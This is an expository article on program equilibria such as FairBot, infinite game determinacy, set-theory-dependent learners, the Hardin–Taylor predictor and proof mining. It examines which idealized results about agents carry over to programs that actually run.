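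Prediction alone does not guarantee cooperation. If a program uses a reflective oracle to match its opponent's probability of cooperating, then any shared probability, including zero, is a consistent outcome for two copies of the program. The online post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* therefore considers a "NicerBot" that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than its opponent. When two NicerBots play each other, the only consistent outcome is that both cooperate with probability 1.

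Researchers disagree about whether simulation or proof search takes less computation. Oesterheld argued that simulation does. Critch and colleagues replied that a proof search could be faster than mutual simulation if it first tries hypotheses that cut off loops of mutual reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, later gave another reason to prefer simulation. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, but a program can still simulate it.

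### Shared theories and readable code

Two FairBots that use different theories still cooperate if both theories contain a common part that can carry out Löb's argument about both programs. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two theories contradict each other. But the false axiom makes the second FairBot exploitable. Against an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, its theory proves that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and the opponent defects.

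Access to the code is a more serious limitation. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and say their theorems do not yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, program equilibria without randomization produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

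Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial access, using eight simple programs that receive imperfect information about which program they face. In one setting, a program cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to opponents it would cooperate with. Every equilibrium is mutual defection when the information removes 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appears at 48%. Programs that require certainty before cooperating need complete access. The calculation assumes that the short consistency proofs in question do not exist.

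In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras argues that language-model agents are too opaque for one to read another's code, and proposes that they make binding commitments through a verified intermediary. Models can also avoid the problem by writing short programs that play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submitted Python programs that could read each other's source code, and populations of these models converged to approximate program equilibria.

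## Results that do depend on set theory: infinite games, learners and predictors

Most of the existence theorems discussed so far need at most weak König's lemma, even where the original proofs used more. Some other theorems about idealized players, learners and predictors cannot be proved without much stronger axioms.

Games in which players take turns show how this need arises. Suppose two players see every move, chance plays no part, each move offers finitely many options, and somebody must win within 100 moves. Backward induction finds which player can force a win. We mark each finished position with its winner, then work backward. If the player whose turn it is can move to a position with their own mark, the current position gets that player's mark. Otherwise it gets the opponent's. The player whose mark is on the starting position can win by always moving to positions with their own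 mark. A program can carry out this procedure, and RCA₀ proves that it works. Neither player has to randomize, as players may have to in a Nash equilibrium.

### Games without a fixed end

In the infinite games that David Gale and Frank Stewart introduced in 1953, two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting sequence is in the game's payoff set, and the second player wins otherwise. A game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy.

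The table covers games in which the winner is always clear after finitely many moves. Aguilera and Kouptchinsky (2025) proved the result about two legal moves in *Binary Choice Games and Arithmetical Comprehension*, which also lists the other equivalences.

| Options at each turn | Length | Theory needed to prove all such games determined |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Fixed | RCA₀ |
| 0 or 1 | No fixed limit | WKL₀ |
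| Any natural number | Fixed, at least three moves | ACA₀ |
| At most two legal moves, with any numbers | No fixed limit | ACA₀ |
| Any natural number | No fixed limit | ATR₀ |

If every choice is 0 or 1, the positions in which nobody has won yet form a binary tree. The tree has no infinite path because every play produces a winner, so it is finite by weak König's lemma. The game therefore has a maximum length, and backward induction solves it.

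If the players may choose any natural number, three moves are enough to encode the halting problem. The first player names a program, the second player names a number t, and the first player then names a number t′. The first player wins if the program stops within t′ steps but not within t. The second player can always win by naming a t at least as large as the program's running time, or any t if the program never stops. But every winning strategy for the second player solves the halting problem, because if the program is still running after t steps, it will never stop.

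In the games of Aguilera and Kouptchinsky, a position has at most two legal moves, but the numbers representing those moves can be arbitrarily large. A program can check whether a given move is legal, but it cannot always tell whether a position has a second legal move. This raises the strength needed from WKL₀ to ACA₀.

When a game has no limit on its options or its length, backward induction may have to continue past every finite stage. Suppose the first player names a number n and the game then lasts n more moves. Backward induction marks the position after this choice at stage n, so it may not mark the starting position until after all the finite stages. More complicated games need stages numbered by larger countable ordinals. ATR₀ allows this kind of repetition, and John Steel proved in 1977 that ATR₀ is equivalent to the determinacy of these games.

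Steel proved the same for open games, in which the attacker can win only at some finite stage and the defender wins by preventing this forever. If the attacker has no winning strategy, the defender can win by always moving to a position where the attacker still has none. According to *Open determinacy for class games* (2015), Stephen Simpson said that Steel's theorem strongly influenced the beginnings of reverse mathematics.

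### How uncomputable a winning strategy can be

The Turing jump of an oracle is the halting problem for programs that use that oracle. A set is arithmetical if we can compute it from an oracle obtained by taking finitely many jumps, starting from the empty set. It is hyperarithmetical if we can compute it after continuing the jumps along some computable well-ordering.

Blass (1972), in *Complexity of winning strategies*, proved that a game has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy if every play ends with a win for one of the players and a program can recognize when either has won. The function that assigns each position to the player who can win from there is the only one that satisfies certain arithmetical conditions, and every function that such conditions single out is hyperarithmetical. The player who can win from the start does so by always moving to the first position that this function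 assigns to them.

No lower level of the hierarchy is enough for all these games. For any hyperarithmetical set A, Blass constructs a game in which every winning strategy computes A. The first player names a number n, and the second player says whether n is in A. Each player must then list an infinite descending sequence in a computable ordering assigned to them, and the first to fail loses. The second player's ordering has such a sequence only if the answer was right, and the first player's only if it was wrong. The second player has a winning strategy, and any such strategy must answer correctly for every n.

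An open game can have a winning strategy but no hyperarithmetical one. Blass gives an example using a computable ordering that has infinite descending sequences but no hyperarithmetical ones. The second player, as defender, wins by listing such a sequence, and the first player's moves have no effect. The game resembles the one-player game of Peng and Peng, where the player looks for an infinite path through a binary tree, but here a node can have infinitely many branches, so compactness fails and the low basis theorem does not apply. This can happen only when the defender has the winning strategy. *Gδσ-games and generalized computation* (2015) cites another theorem of Blass, which states that if the attacker can win an open game with computable rules, the attacker has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy.

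The same difference affects how hard it is to find a winning strategy when one exists. *Searching for an analogue of ATR in the Weihrauch lattice* (2018) shows that, for an attacker, this is as hard as finding the path through an infinitely branching tree that has exactly one path. For a defender, it is as hard as finding a path through an infinitely branching tree that has at least one, because a defender's strategy wins if and only if no finite play that follows it is lost.

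Even a game with simple rules can require a very complex winning strategy. *Infinite Games Specified by 2-Tape Automata* (2013) describes a game whose winning plays are defined by a finite-state machine with a single counter. The second player can win, but not with any hyperarithmetical strategy. This problem doesn't arise in the repeated games that agents with reflective oracles learn to play, because later rounds have less weight, so planning far enough ahead is nearly optimal. When only winning counts, a strategy that follows a descending sequence for a million moves and then fails is no better than one that fails immediately.

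### Borel games and the power set

Borel sets are those we can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. For example, the plays in which the first player chooses 7 infinitely often form a Borel set, although no finite part of a play determines whether the play belongs to the set. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that every game with a Borel payoff set is determined.

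Martin's later, simpler proof replaces each game with a larger one in which the players commit themselves early. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2025) verifies a version of this proof in about 5,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. In the basic step, the first player is the defender, and their opening move in the larger game includes a plan that restricts their own later moves. The second player must then either name a finite sequence of moves that fits the plan and leads to certain victory, or concede by announcing a plan that is sure to lose. The winner is therefore clear after two moves, and a winning strategy for the larger game can be converted into one for the original.

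This step enlarges the set of possible moves, because plans have become moves. If the original moves are natural numbers, there are as many plans as real numbers. Repeating the step requires plans for a game whose moves include real numbers, and there are as many of these as sets of real numbers. Each repetition uses the power set axiom, the axiom that the subsets of any set form a set. More complicated Borel sets need more repetitions, and no countable ordinal number of repetitions is enough for all Borel sets.

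In 1971, before Martin had found a proof, Harvey Friedman showed that every proof must repeat the power set in this way. Any single Borel game needs only countably many repetitions, but the theorem for all Borel games needs uncountably many. Even full second-order arithmetic, which guarantees the existence of every set of natural numbers that we can define by quantifying over such sets, proves determinacy only for the lowest levels of the Borel sets. Level one consists of the open sets, and each later level consists of countable unions of complements of sets from the level before. Friedman showed that second-order arithmetic cannot prove determinacy for level five, and Martin later showed that it cannot for level four either.

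The strength of Borel determinacy does not come from the axiom of choice, because ZF proves the theorem when moves are natural numbers and each Borel set comes with a description of how to build it. Choice implies that some games are not determined. Gale and Stewart used it to put all strategies in a transfinite list. For each strategy in turn, they chose a play that follows it and that they had not already used, and awarded that play to the opponent, so neither player has a winning strategy. *A Brief History of Determinacy* points out that the construction doesn't define the payoff set explicitly.

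If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove determinacy for analytic sets, which are continuous images of Borel sets. Martin proved analytic determinacy in 1970 by assuming a measurable cardinal, an infinite size much larger than the inaccessible cardinals that Fallenstein and Kumar used. Manthe notes that Lean's logic, which is slightly stronger than ZFC, cannot prove analytic determinacy either if it is consistent.

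### A learner that depends on the size of the continuum

Learning theorists also use infinite games. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) constructs learning algorithms from winning strategies, which must be measurable. Roughly, a function is measurable if, for any range of outputs, the set of inputs that lead to it has a well-defined probability. An appendix describes a game with random data in which the learner follows a fixed, trivial strategy, yet the event "the learner wins in the second round" has no well-defined probability. The example assumes the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers.

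A learning problem can depend on set theory even when every probability is well defined. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, study a learner that sees random samples from an unknown distribution and must output a finite set with nearly the highest possible probability. One motivation is a website choosing an advertisement likely to interest its next visitor. In the main example, the samples are numbers in [0,1] drawn from a distribution concentrated on countably many points, so finite sets can have probability as close to 1 as we like. The learner may choose the number of samples in advance but must succeed for every such distribution.

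The learner's answer has to include numbers it has not seen, because the samples alone can hold too little of the probability. If a million numbers are equally likely, 100 samples capture at most one ten-thousandth of it.

This is easy if the samples are natural numbers, because the learner can output every number up to the largest sample. It misses a third or more of the probability only if all its samples fall in an initial range of numbers whose total probability is at most 2/3. With three samples, the chance of this is at most 8/27, or about 30%, whatever the distribution.

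For other domains, Ben-David and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two partners. Alice receives a finite set S and sends Bob some of its members. Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of S. If S consists of natural numbers, Alice can send the largest, and Bob replies with every number up to it. Ben-David and colleagues ask whether some fixed number of members is enough for every S.

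If a message of at most d points is always enough for Bob to name all the points, then we can build a learner. It draws m samples and outputs every point Bob would name in reply to any d or fewer of them. Suppose we then draw one more point. Some set of at most d of the m + 1 points would make Bob name them all, so the learner can miss the extra point only if it is in that set. Each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the extra one, so the learner misses it with probability at most d/(m + 1).

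Conversely, suppose a learner with d samples captures more than two thirds of the probability at least two thirds of the time. Let Alice's set contain more than 3d/2 equally likely points. Any d samples cover less than two thirds of the set, so for some samples the learner must name a point in the set that was not sampled. Alice can leave out this point, since Bob can recover it by running the learner on every possible list of d samples from the remaining points. She repeats this until at most 3d/2 points are left. If Bob knows how many points she started with, he can reverse all the steps.

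The number of points Alice needs depends on the size of the domain. Infinite sizes begin with ℵ₀, the size of the natural numbers, and continue with ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. We can order a domain of size ℵ₁ so that each element has only countably many predecessors. For each element x, we choose a numbered list of its predecessors. Alice sends the largest element x of S and the element of S that comes latest in x's list. Bob replies with x and everything in x's list up to and including that element. So two points are enough for ℵ₁, and by the same method three are enough for ℵ₂.

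One point is not enough for an uncountable domain. Let Y be a countably infinite subset of the domain. Bob's replies to single elements of Y contain only countably many points, so some x in the domain is in none of them. If Alice receives x and an element y of Y, she cannot send y, because Bob's reply would miss x. She must send x for every y, so Bob's reply to x would have to contain all of Y, which is impossible because his reply is finite. Ben-David and colleagues extend this argument to show that k + 1 points are enough if and only if the domain has size at most ℵₖ.

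A learner for [0,1] therefore exists if and only if the size of the real numbers is ℵₙ for some natural number n. Work by Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen implies that ZFC, if consistent, does not settle whether it is. If the continuum hypothesis holds, the size is ℵ₁ and Alice needs two points. In that case, 17 samples are enough to capture more than two thirds of the probability at least two thirds of the time. If the size is larger than every ℵₙ, no number of samples is enough.

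In standard classification problems, a number called the VC dimension determines whether a class of sets is learnable, and we can confirm that it is at least d by examining finitely many points and sets. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no quantity of this kind can determine learnability in their problem. They compare two models of set theory that have the same real numbers and the same finite sets of reals. All such finite checks give the same results in both models, but a learner exists in only one.

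### Why no algorithm is such a learner

The learner in these results can be any function from samples to finite sets, whether or not a program can compute it. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objects that the learner's construction relies on the axiom of choice to order the real numbers and to choose a list for each one. He shows that no learner for [0,1] is Borel measurable, whatever the size of the continuum.

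The argument is simplest for continuous functions. Suppose Alice always shortens a set of m + 1 numbers by leaving one out, and her message varies continuously with the set. As the numbers move without meeting, the omitted number must keep its rank, such as largest or second largest. Any set of m + 1 numbers can be moved into any other in this way, so Alice always omits the number of the same rank. If she omits the largest, she sends the same message for infinitely many sets that differ only in their largest number, and Bob's finite reply cannot contain all those numbers. A Borel measurable function is continuous on a large enough part of the space for a similar argument to work.

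Hart concludes that the original result should have been called "EMX-learning is impossible", where EMX is the name of the learning problem. *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued measurable cardinals* (2020) extends his argument to the larger class of Lebesgue measurable functions.

ZFC therefore settles the question if the learner must be a program. Once we fix a binary expansion for every number, a program that reads its samples digit by digit and outputs a finite set computes a Borel measurable function, so it cannot be a learner, even with an oracle.

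The dependence on set theory also disappears if the samples come from data that a computer can store exactly. For a finite domain, the learner can output the whole domain. For fractions, Hart notes that a program can number them and use the method for natural numbers, although he leaves open whether this learner would be useful. The bound of three samples applies here too, but if a sampled fraction is number 2⁶⁴ in the list, the learner must output more than 10¹⁹ fractions.

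### Predicting an arbitrary function

In 2008 Christopher Hardin and Alan Taylor used the axiom of choice to construct a predictor that seems even more powerful. A function f assigns a state to every moment of time, represented by a real number. At each time t, the predictor is given the values of f before t and guesses f(t). If f is continuous and its values are numbers, the guess can be the limit of the past values. For any f, even one that jumps at every moment, Hardin and Taylor's predictor is wrong at only countably many times.

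The axiom of choice lets us well-order all functions from times to states, so that every non-empty collection of them has a first member. At time t, the predictor finds the first function that agrees with f at all earlier times and guesses that function's value at t. The ordering plays the role that a preference for short programs plays in Solomonoff induction, but it need not be related to simplicity.

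In *Does the Hardin–Taylor Predictor Actually Predict the Future?*, Yurtsever (2026) gives a short proof that the predictor makes only countably many mistakes. As time passes, the predictor sees more of f, which can rule functions out but never bring them back, so its chosen function can only move later in the ordering. Each mistake rules out the current choice and forces a move. An infinite sequence of mistakes going back in time would therefore give an infinite sequence of chosen functions going back in the ordering, which a well-ordering does not allow. So every mistake except the last, if there is one, is followed by a next mistake, with a gap between them. Each gap contains a fraction that lies in no other gap, and there are only countably many fractions.

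Hardin and Taylor also found a version for a predictor that does not know what time it is. In *How robustly can you predict the future?*, Cox and Elpers (2022) describe later work on predictors whose guesses must stay the same when time is stretched or distorted. A predictor can meet this requirement for uniform stretching, but not for every smooth distortion.

Cox and Elpers quote Hardin and Taylor's warning that their results "do not give a practical means of predicting the future". One reason is that the guarantee applies only after we know the whole function. Yurtsever compares a function that is always 0 with one that changes from 0 to 1 at time 0. Both have the same past at that time, so the predictor makes the same guess for both and must be wrong about one of them. The past alone doesn't determine whether the present is one of the predictor's countably many failures.

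The small number of failures also does not mean that a forecast is likely to be right. If we fix a function and pick a time at random from an interval, the predictor is right with probability 1. But a forecaster knows the time and the past, and does not know the future. If we fix a time and a past and pick the continuation at random, the predictor is wrong with probability 1 for any distribution in which no single next value has positive probability.

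A version with coin tosses shows how the predictor depends on the axiom of choice. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed every day of an infinite past, and each day a player guesses the toss knowing all the earlier ones. The Hardin–Taylor method never produces an infinite sequence of mistakes going back in time, so the player makes only finitely many mistakes up to today. But if the player's strategy were measurable, each guess would have a 1/2 chance of being wrong regardless of the earlier tosses, and infinitely many would be wrong with probability 1. The strategy is therefore not measurable, so no program can carry it out, even with an oracle. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that such a strategy exists. Saharon Shelah showed that ZF is consistent with every set of real numbers having the Baire property, another form of regularity, and a similar argument rules out the strategy in that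 case.

Pruss (2015) gives a strategy that guarantees less but does not need the axiom of choice. The player guesses heads if infinitely many earlier tosses were heads, and tails otherwise. Only finitely many tosses separate any two days, so the player makes the same guess every day. That guess is right infinitely often if there were infinitely many heads, and on all but finitely many days if there were not.

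Real forecasters have only finitely many measurements. Urenda, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Unfortunately, the Universal Predictor Cannot Be Made Constructive*, observe that after any finite list of measured values, any predictor, with or without the axiom of choice, is right for only one of the infinitely many real numbers that could come next. They note that restricting the possible functions removes this problem. For example, three values determine a polynomial of degree at most two, and therefore all its later values.

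A program can carry out the idea behind the Hardin–Taylor predictor if time moves in steps from a first moment and a program can list the possible sequences and calculate their terms. The predictor follows the first sequence on the list that agrees with the past. Each mistake rules out at least one sequence for good, so if the true sequence is number 1,000 on the list, the predictor makes at most 999 mistakes. The list supplies the ordering, so this version does not need the axiom of choice. But no such list can contain every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, by the usual diagonal argument.

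## What the axioms behind a proof imply for a program that runs

A program takes the same steps whatever axioms anyone uses to reason about it. Axioms affect what we can conclude about those steps, such as whether the program stops, how long it takes, and whether its output has some property. As Eastaugh notes, if a theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma, every proof of it must use a principle that implies the existence of sets that no program can compute. But many conclusions about programs don't depend on such principles, even when the original proof uses them.

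### Conclusions that do not need weak König's lemma

"This program stops on every input" is a Π⁰₂ statement, meaning it has the form "for every number n there is a number t that passes a certain finite check". Here the check is whether the program stops within t steps on input n. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is a theory about programs that always stop because they fix the number of repetitions of every loop before starting it. PRA is much weaker than PA and has no axioms about infinite sets.

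WKL₀ proves a Π⁰₂ statement only if PRA does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to three results. Charles Parsons showed in 1970 that PA with a restricted form of induction proves no Π⁰₂ statements that PRA doesn't. Harvey Friedman showed in 1976 that RCA₀ proves the same statements of arithmetic as this restricted version of PA. Leo Harrington showed that WKL₀ proves no Π¹₁ statements, which have the form "every set of natural numbers has this arithmetical property", that RCA₀ doesn't.

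Suppose RCA₀ does not prove some Π¹₁ statement, which says that every set of natural numbers has a certain arithmetical property. Then RCA₀ has a countable model in which some set X lacks the property. Harrington showed how to add sets to any such model, without changing its natural numbers, until every infinite binary tree in it has an infinite path. X still lacks the property, because the property depends only on X and the numbers. The enlarged model satisfies WKL₀, so WKL₀ does not prove the statement either.

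WKL₀ proves that every continuous game with finitely many players has a rational ε-equilibrium, by rounding an exact equilibrium. A set of numbers can encode the game, and the rest of the claim is about numbers, so the claim is Π¹₁ and, by Harrington's theorem, RCA₀ proves it too. Peng and Peng showed this directly with grids. Harrington's theorem does not apply to the claim that exact equilibria exist, because that claim has the form "for every set there is another set".

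These results also limit running times. If WKL₀ proves that a program stops on every input, then some primitive recursive function bounds how long it runs. The bound may be enormous, since primitive recursive functions include towers of exponentials whose height depends on the input. The Ackermann–Péter function eventually outgrows all of them. Its rules are

π(0, x) = x + 1,

π(i + 1, 0) = π(i, 1),

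π(i + 1, x + 1) = π(i, π(i + 1, x)),

and π(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. WKL₀ cannot prove that a program for this function always stops, but ACA₀ can.

In 1985, Wilfried Sieg described a primitive recursive procedure that converts any WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₂ statement into a PRA proof. An agent that reasons in PRA could therefore use an assistant that reasons in WKL₀, as long as it converts and checks every proof. It could not skip the checks because, as John Burgess observed, someone who accepts only PRA cannot accept the general claim that all the converted proofs are sound, since that would imply the consistency of PRA. Agents face the same obstacle with their successors' proofs. The converted proofs may also be far longer than the originals, which matters for programs like FairBot_k that search only for short ones.

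### Removing the axiom of choice

A similar result holds for the axiom of choice. Kurt Gödel constructed a universe of sets, called L, inside any universe that satisfies ZF. He built it in stages, each adding only the subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define. We can order the sets in L, first by stage and then by defining formula. This gives a rule for choosing an element from any non-empty set, so the axiom of choice holds in L.

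The constructible universe L has the same natural numbers as the full universe of sets. If ZFC proves a statement of arithmetic, ZF can prove that the statement holds in L, and therefore that it is true. So if ZFC proves that a program stops, ZF can prove it too, without the axiom of choice.

Joseph Shoenfield extended this in 1961 to statements of the form "for every set X of natural numbers there is a set Y that stands in a given arithmetical relation to X". Many exact objects are covered, including equilibria of continuous games and reflective oracles. Even if every known proof that reflective oracles exist had used the axiom of choice, Shoenfield's theorem would have shown that ZF alone proves they exist. The continuum hypothesis also holds in L, so we can remove it from proofs of such statements in the same way.

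Shoenfield's theorem does not cover the learner of Ben-David and colleagues or the Hardin–Taylor predictor, because both involve arbitrary functions on the real numbers, and sets of natural numbers cannot encode such functions. The theorem also does not guarantee that an object proved to exist is computable. For example, ZF proves that Kleene's tree has an infinite path, but no program can compute one.

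| Axioms used in the proof | Form of the conclusion | Weaker theory that also proves it |
|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | A program stops on every input | PRA |
| WKL₀ | Every set of numbers has an arithmetical property | RCA₀ |
| ACA₀ | Any statement of arithmetic | PA |
| ZFC | Any statement of arithmetic | ZF |
| ZFC | For every set of numbers there is another in an arithmetical relation to it | ZF |

Large cardinal assumptions are different because they can settle questions about programs that ZFC leaves open. Suppose we write a FairBot that searches for proofs in ZFC instead of PA. Like the original, it defects against DefectBot if and only if the theory it uses is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this FairBot will defect, but ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal can prove it. Someone who rejects inaccessible cardinals can run the program, but no finite run will show that its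 search for a contradiction will fail.

### Extracting bounds from proofs

The theorems about WKL₀ guarantee that some bound exists, but a programmer needs one small enough to use. Proof mining is the search for such bounds in existing proofs. According to *Proof Theory* (2017), Georg Kreisel called the idea "unwinding proofs". *Proof mining and probability theory* (2024) credits Ulrich Kohlenbach and his collaborators with making it a field of its own in the 1990s. According to *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007), proof mining can be expected to succeed because most ordinary proofs fit into theories much weaker than set theory, and logicians have general methods for finding the constructive content of proofs in those theories.

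*On the removal of weak compactness arguments in proof mining* (2018) describes how researchers check informally that a proof would fit into a suitable formal system, then replace each step with a quantitative version and look for numbers that satisfy it. They can often leave out the strongest principles. For example, if a proof uses the exact minimum of some quantity, a value close to the minimum may be enough.

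A map f that halves all distances is a simple illustration. If x and y are both fixed points, the distance between them equals the distance between f(x) and f(y), which is half as large, so it must be zero. For the quantitative version, suppose f moves x and y by less than δ each. Going from x to f(x), then to f(y), then to y gives

d(x, y) < δ + d(x, y)/2 + δ,

so d(x, y) < 4δ. A proof that two exact solutions are equal has become a bound on the distance between two approximate ones. If y is the true fixed point, the bound shows how far a near miss can be from it.

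Uniqueness can make a solution computable even if the proof that it exists uses weak König's lemma. Simpson (2005), in *Π^0_1 Sets and Models of WKL*, shows that adding the following principle to WKL₀ proves no new statements of arithmetic: if exactly one set has some property defined in terms of X, a program with access to X can compute that set. For a continuous game with computable payoffs and a single equilibrium, a program can compute the equilibrium by ruling out regions that don't contain it until the remaining region is as small as we like.

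Many processes converge without any computable bound on how long they take. Suppose we estimate the probability that a program M outputs 1 by following all its possible coin tosses for t steps. The estimate never falls as t grows and never exceeds 1, so it converges. But *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) restates the known result that a computable sequence of this kind can have an uncomputable limit. When the limit is uncomputable, no program can calculate how large t must be for the estimate to be within a given distance of it.

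We can still find a long period during which the estimate hardly changes, a property that Terence Tao named metastability. If we divide the first 100 million steps into 100 blocks of a million, the estimate cannot rise by more than 0.01 in every block without exceeding 1, so it rises by at most 0.01 in at least one block. The argument also works if the blocks grow at any rate we choose in advance. *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024) uses bounds of this form for random processes. These bounds limit how often the estimate can make a large jump, but not when the last jump will come.

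With stronger assumptions we can calculate when to stop. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025), in *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes*, study methods that improve an estimate using noisy data, as many machine learning algorithms do. They assume that noise can increase the expected distance to the target only by limited amounts, and that a known function bounds the average distance between an approximate solution and the target. They calculate a time after which the estimate is unlikely ever to move far from the target again.

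Their proof uses Ville's inequality. In the simplest case, the expected next distance is never greater than the current one, so once the average distance is 0.001, the chance that the distance ever reaches 0.1 again is at most 1%. The second assumption is a quantitative form of uniqueness. Neri and colleagues say that without an assumption of this general kind, bounds like those for metastability are the best possible.

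Proof mining cannot extract a program from every classical theorem. Sanders (2016), in *The computational content of Nonstandard Analysis*, notes that excluded middle alone proves some fairly simple statements that have no computational content. One such statement is that for every program there is a time t by which it has stopped if it ever will. If the program stops, t can be its running time, and if it never stops, any t works. But a program that computed such a t for every program would solve the halting problem.

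### What does not carry over

A guarantee about an exact object may fail for an approximation to it. Kohlenbach (2026), in *On the Computational Content of Moduli of Regularity and their Logical Strength*, studies functions that take a distance and return an accuracy that guarantees an approximate solution is within that distance of an exact one. With such a function, a program can find an exact solution to a continuous equation on a compact space, if one exists. It finds an approximate solution guaranteed to be within 1/4 of an exact one, then searches nearby for one guaranteed to be within 1/8, and so on.

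The functions f_c show why no program can always calculate the required accuracy. Suppose we want a point within 0.1 of a fixed point. If c is zero, any point that f_c moves by less than 0.1 will do, but if c is tiny but nonzero, the movement must be smaller than c. If c is zero, a program reading its digits has to choose an accuracy after seeing finitely many zeros, and that accuracy may be too coarse for a nonzero c that begins with the same zeros.

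Kohlenbach reports that WKL₀ proves that a suitable accuracy exists for each distance, while the existence of a function that supplies all of them is equivalent to ACA₀. On spaces that are not compact, there may be no suitable accuracy. He cites a map on an infinite-dimensional space that has a fixed point and never increases distances. If we start from a certain point and repeatedly move halfway to the current point's image, the map moves the successive points less and less, but they never converge.

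Approximation often weakens guarantees about payoffs less than guarantees about actions. Suppose a player compares two actions with a reflective oracle that may also answer at random when a probability is within 1/n of the threshold. By the formula of Leike and colleagues, the oracle can then recommend the worse action only if the expected rewards differ by at most 2/n. The player loses little by following that recommendation, though an exact oracle may recommend the other action.

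The oracle remains uncomputable even with this tolerance. A program that always stops and tosses no coins outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. An oracle with a tolerance of 0.1 must therefore answer correctly when we ask whether that probability exceeds 1/2. It solves the consistent guessing problem, so it has PA degree.

A limit computable agent also never signals that its answers are final, even if we know how many times it may change them. The convergence theorems for players with reflective oracles assume that every move uses the oracle's final answers, so they do not cover a real player, who has to move before the approximation is known to have settled. Waiting longer each round may not be enough, because later rounds raise new queries, and no program can calculate how long the answers to these will take to settle.

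Agents built separately may also choose incompatible solutions. Suppose two players each pick heads or tails and win 1 if they match. One player's program finds the equilibrium in which both pick heads, and the other's finds the one in which both pick tails. Both calculations are correct, but the players win nothing. Two reflective oracles can also give opposite answers about a program that never stops. Guarantees for players who share an oracle therefore may not hold for players who use different ones.

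We cannot easily solve this by describing a standard oracle. Simpson presents Friedman's model of WKL₀, in which every definable real number is computable. The model contains reflective oracles, but none of them is computable, so no formula defines one in the model. In ZF we could use the leftmost path, L, through the tree of reflective oracles, but L computes the halting set, so we would lose the advantage of low oracles.

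A program can approximate L by finding the leftmost string of each length in the tree. As the strings get longer, the approximations can move only to the right, so anyone who has L can tell when its first n bits are final. For any program Q, let D be a program that waits for Q to stop. If Q stops after s steps, D uses the approximation of length s to predict D's own output, then outputs the opposite. L correctly predicts every program that outputs 0 or 1, so Q cannot stop once the approximation contains the final values of all the bits needed to predict D. We can use L to calculate when that happens, run Q until then, and conclude that Q runs forever if it hasn't stopped.

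Even a computable solution may take too long to find. *Feasible constructivism* (2026) examines what it means to be able to construct something in practice. A fixed limit on the number of steps leads to a sorites paradox, because one more step never seems to make a practical computation impractical. The paper instead allows any number of steps that is polynomial in the input length. By this standard, finding an ε-equilibrium is probably infeasible, and most primitive recursive bounds are far too large. But a polynomial can also be too large in practice. For an input of length 100, a polynomial of degree 16, like the one in Duclaux and colleagues' bound, can reach 10³².

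### How much the gap matters

The logician Solomon Feferman argued that science needs very little mathematical strength. *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems* (Feferman, 1997) conjectures that a system called W can formalize all or almost all the mathematics that science uses. Feferman named W after Hermann Weyl, whose 1918 book *Das Kontinuum* rebuilt much of analysis without quantifying over all sets of numbers. W proves no statement of arithmetic that PA does not prove. *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics* (Davis, 1998) quotes a message in which Feferman concludes that the usefulness of this mathematics is no argument for real numbers "being embedded in the world". Likewise, the usefulness of reflective oracles in theorems is no reason to expect one in a physical machine.

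Feferman's conjecture fits the theorems about equilibria and reflective oracles well, since PA proves every statement of arithmetic that follows from them in WKL₀. It does not fit the theorem that every open infinite game is determined. That theorem is equivalent to ATR₀, which proves the consistency of PA, so W cannot prove the theorem. A defender can reply that real games end, and that RCA₀ can prove determinacy for games with finitely many options and a fixed length. Feferman's conjecture concerns only the mathematics that we use to study a system. If the system itself acts on proofs in W, we need a stronger theory to prove that W is consistent.

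When a finite check can recognize a solution, any correct proof that a solution exists, even a non-constructive one, shows that a search through all the candidates will end. This is true of ε-equilibria and a logical inductor's daily prices. Constructivists may object that a non-constructive existence proof gives an engineer nothing to build. That objection is stronger for exact equilibria of continuous games and for reflective oracles, because a finite calculation can rule out a wrong candidate but never confirm a right one. It also has force when the search does end, since few engineers would want to run a program that tries every candidate.

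Idealized theorems may still be valuable because they clarify concepts. One test is to limit the agent's resources and check which conclusions still hold. FairBot does well on this test, because its idealized version, though uncomputable, explains how programs with different code can cooperate, and Critch's bounded version cooperates for the same reason. PrudentBot does less well. Its idealized version takes the consistency of PA as an axiom, which hides how long consistency proofs are, and that length can decide a bounded version's move. Reflective oracles have a similar weakness. They show exactly when a program that predicts itself must randomize, but not how agents built by different people would come to share the same oracle.
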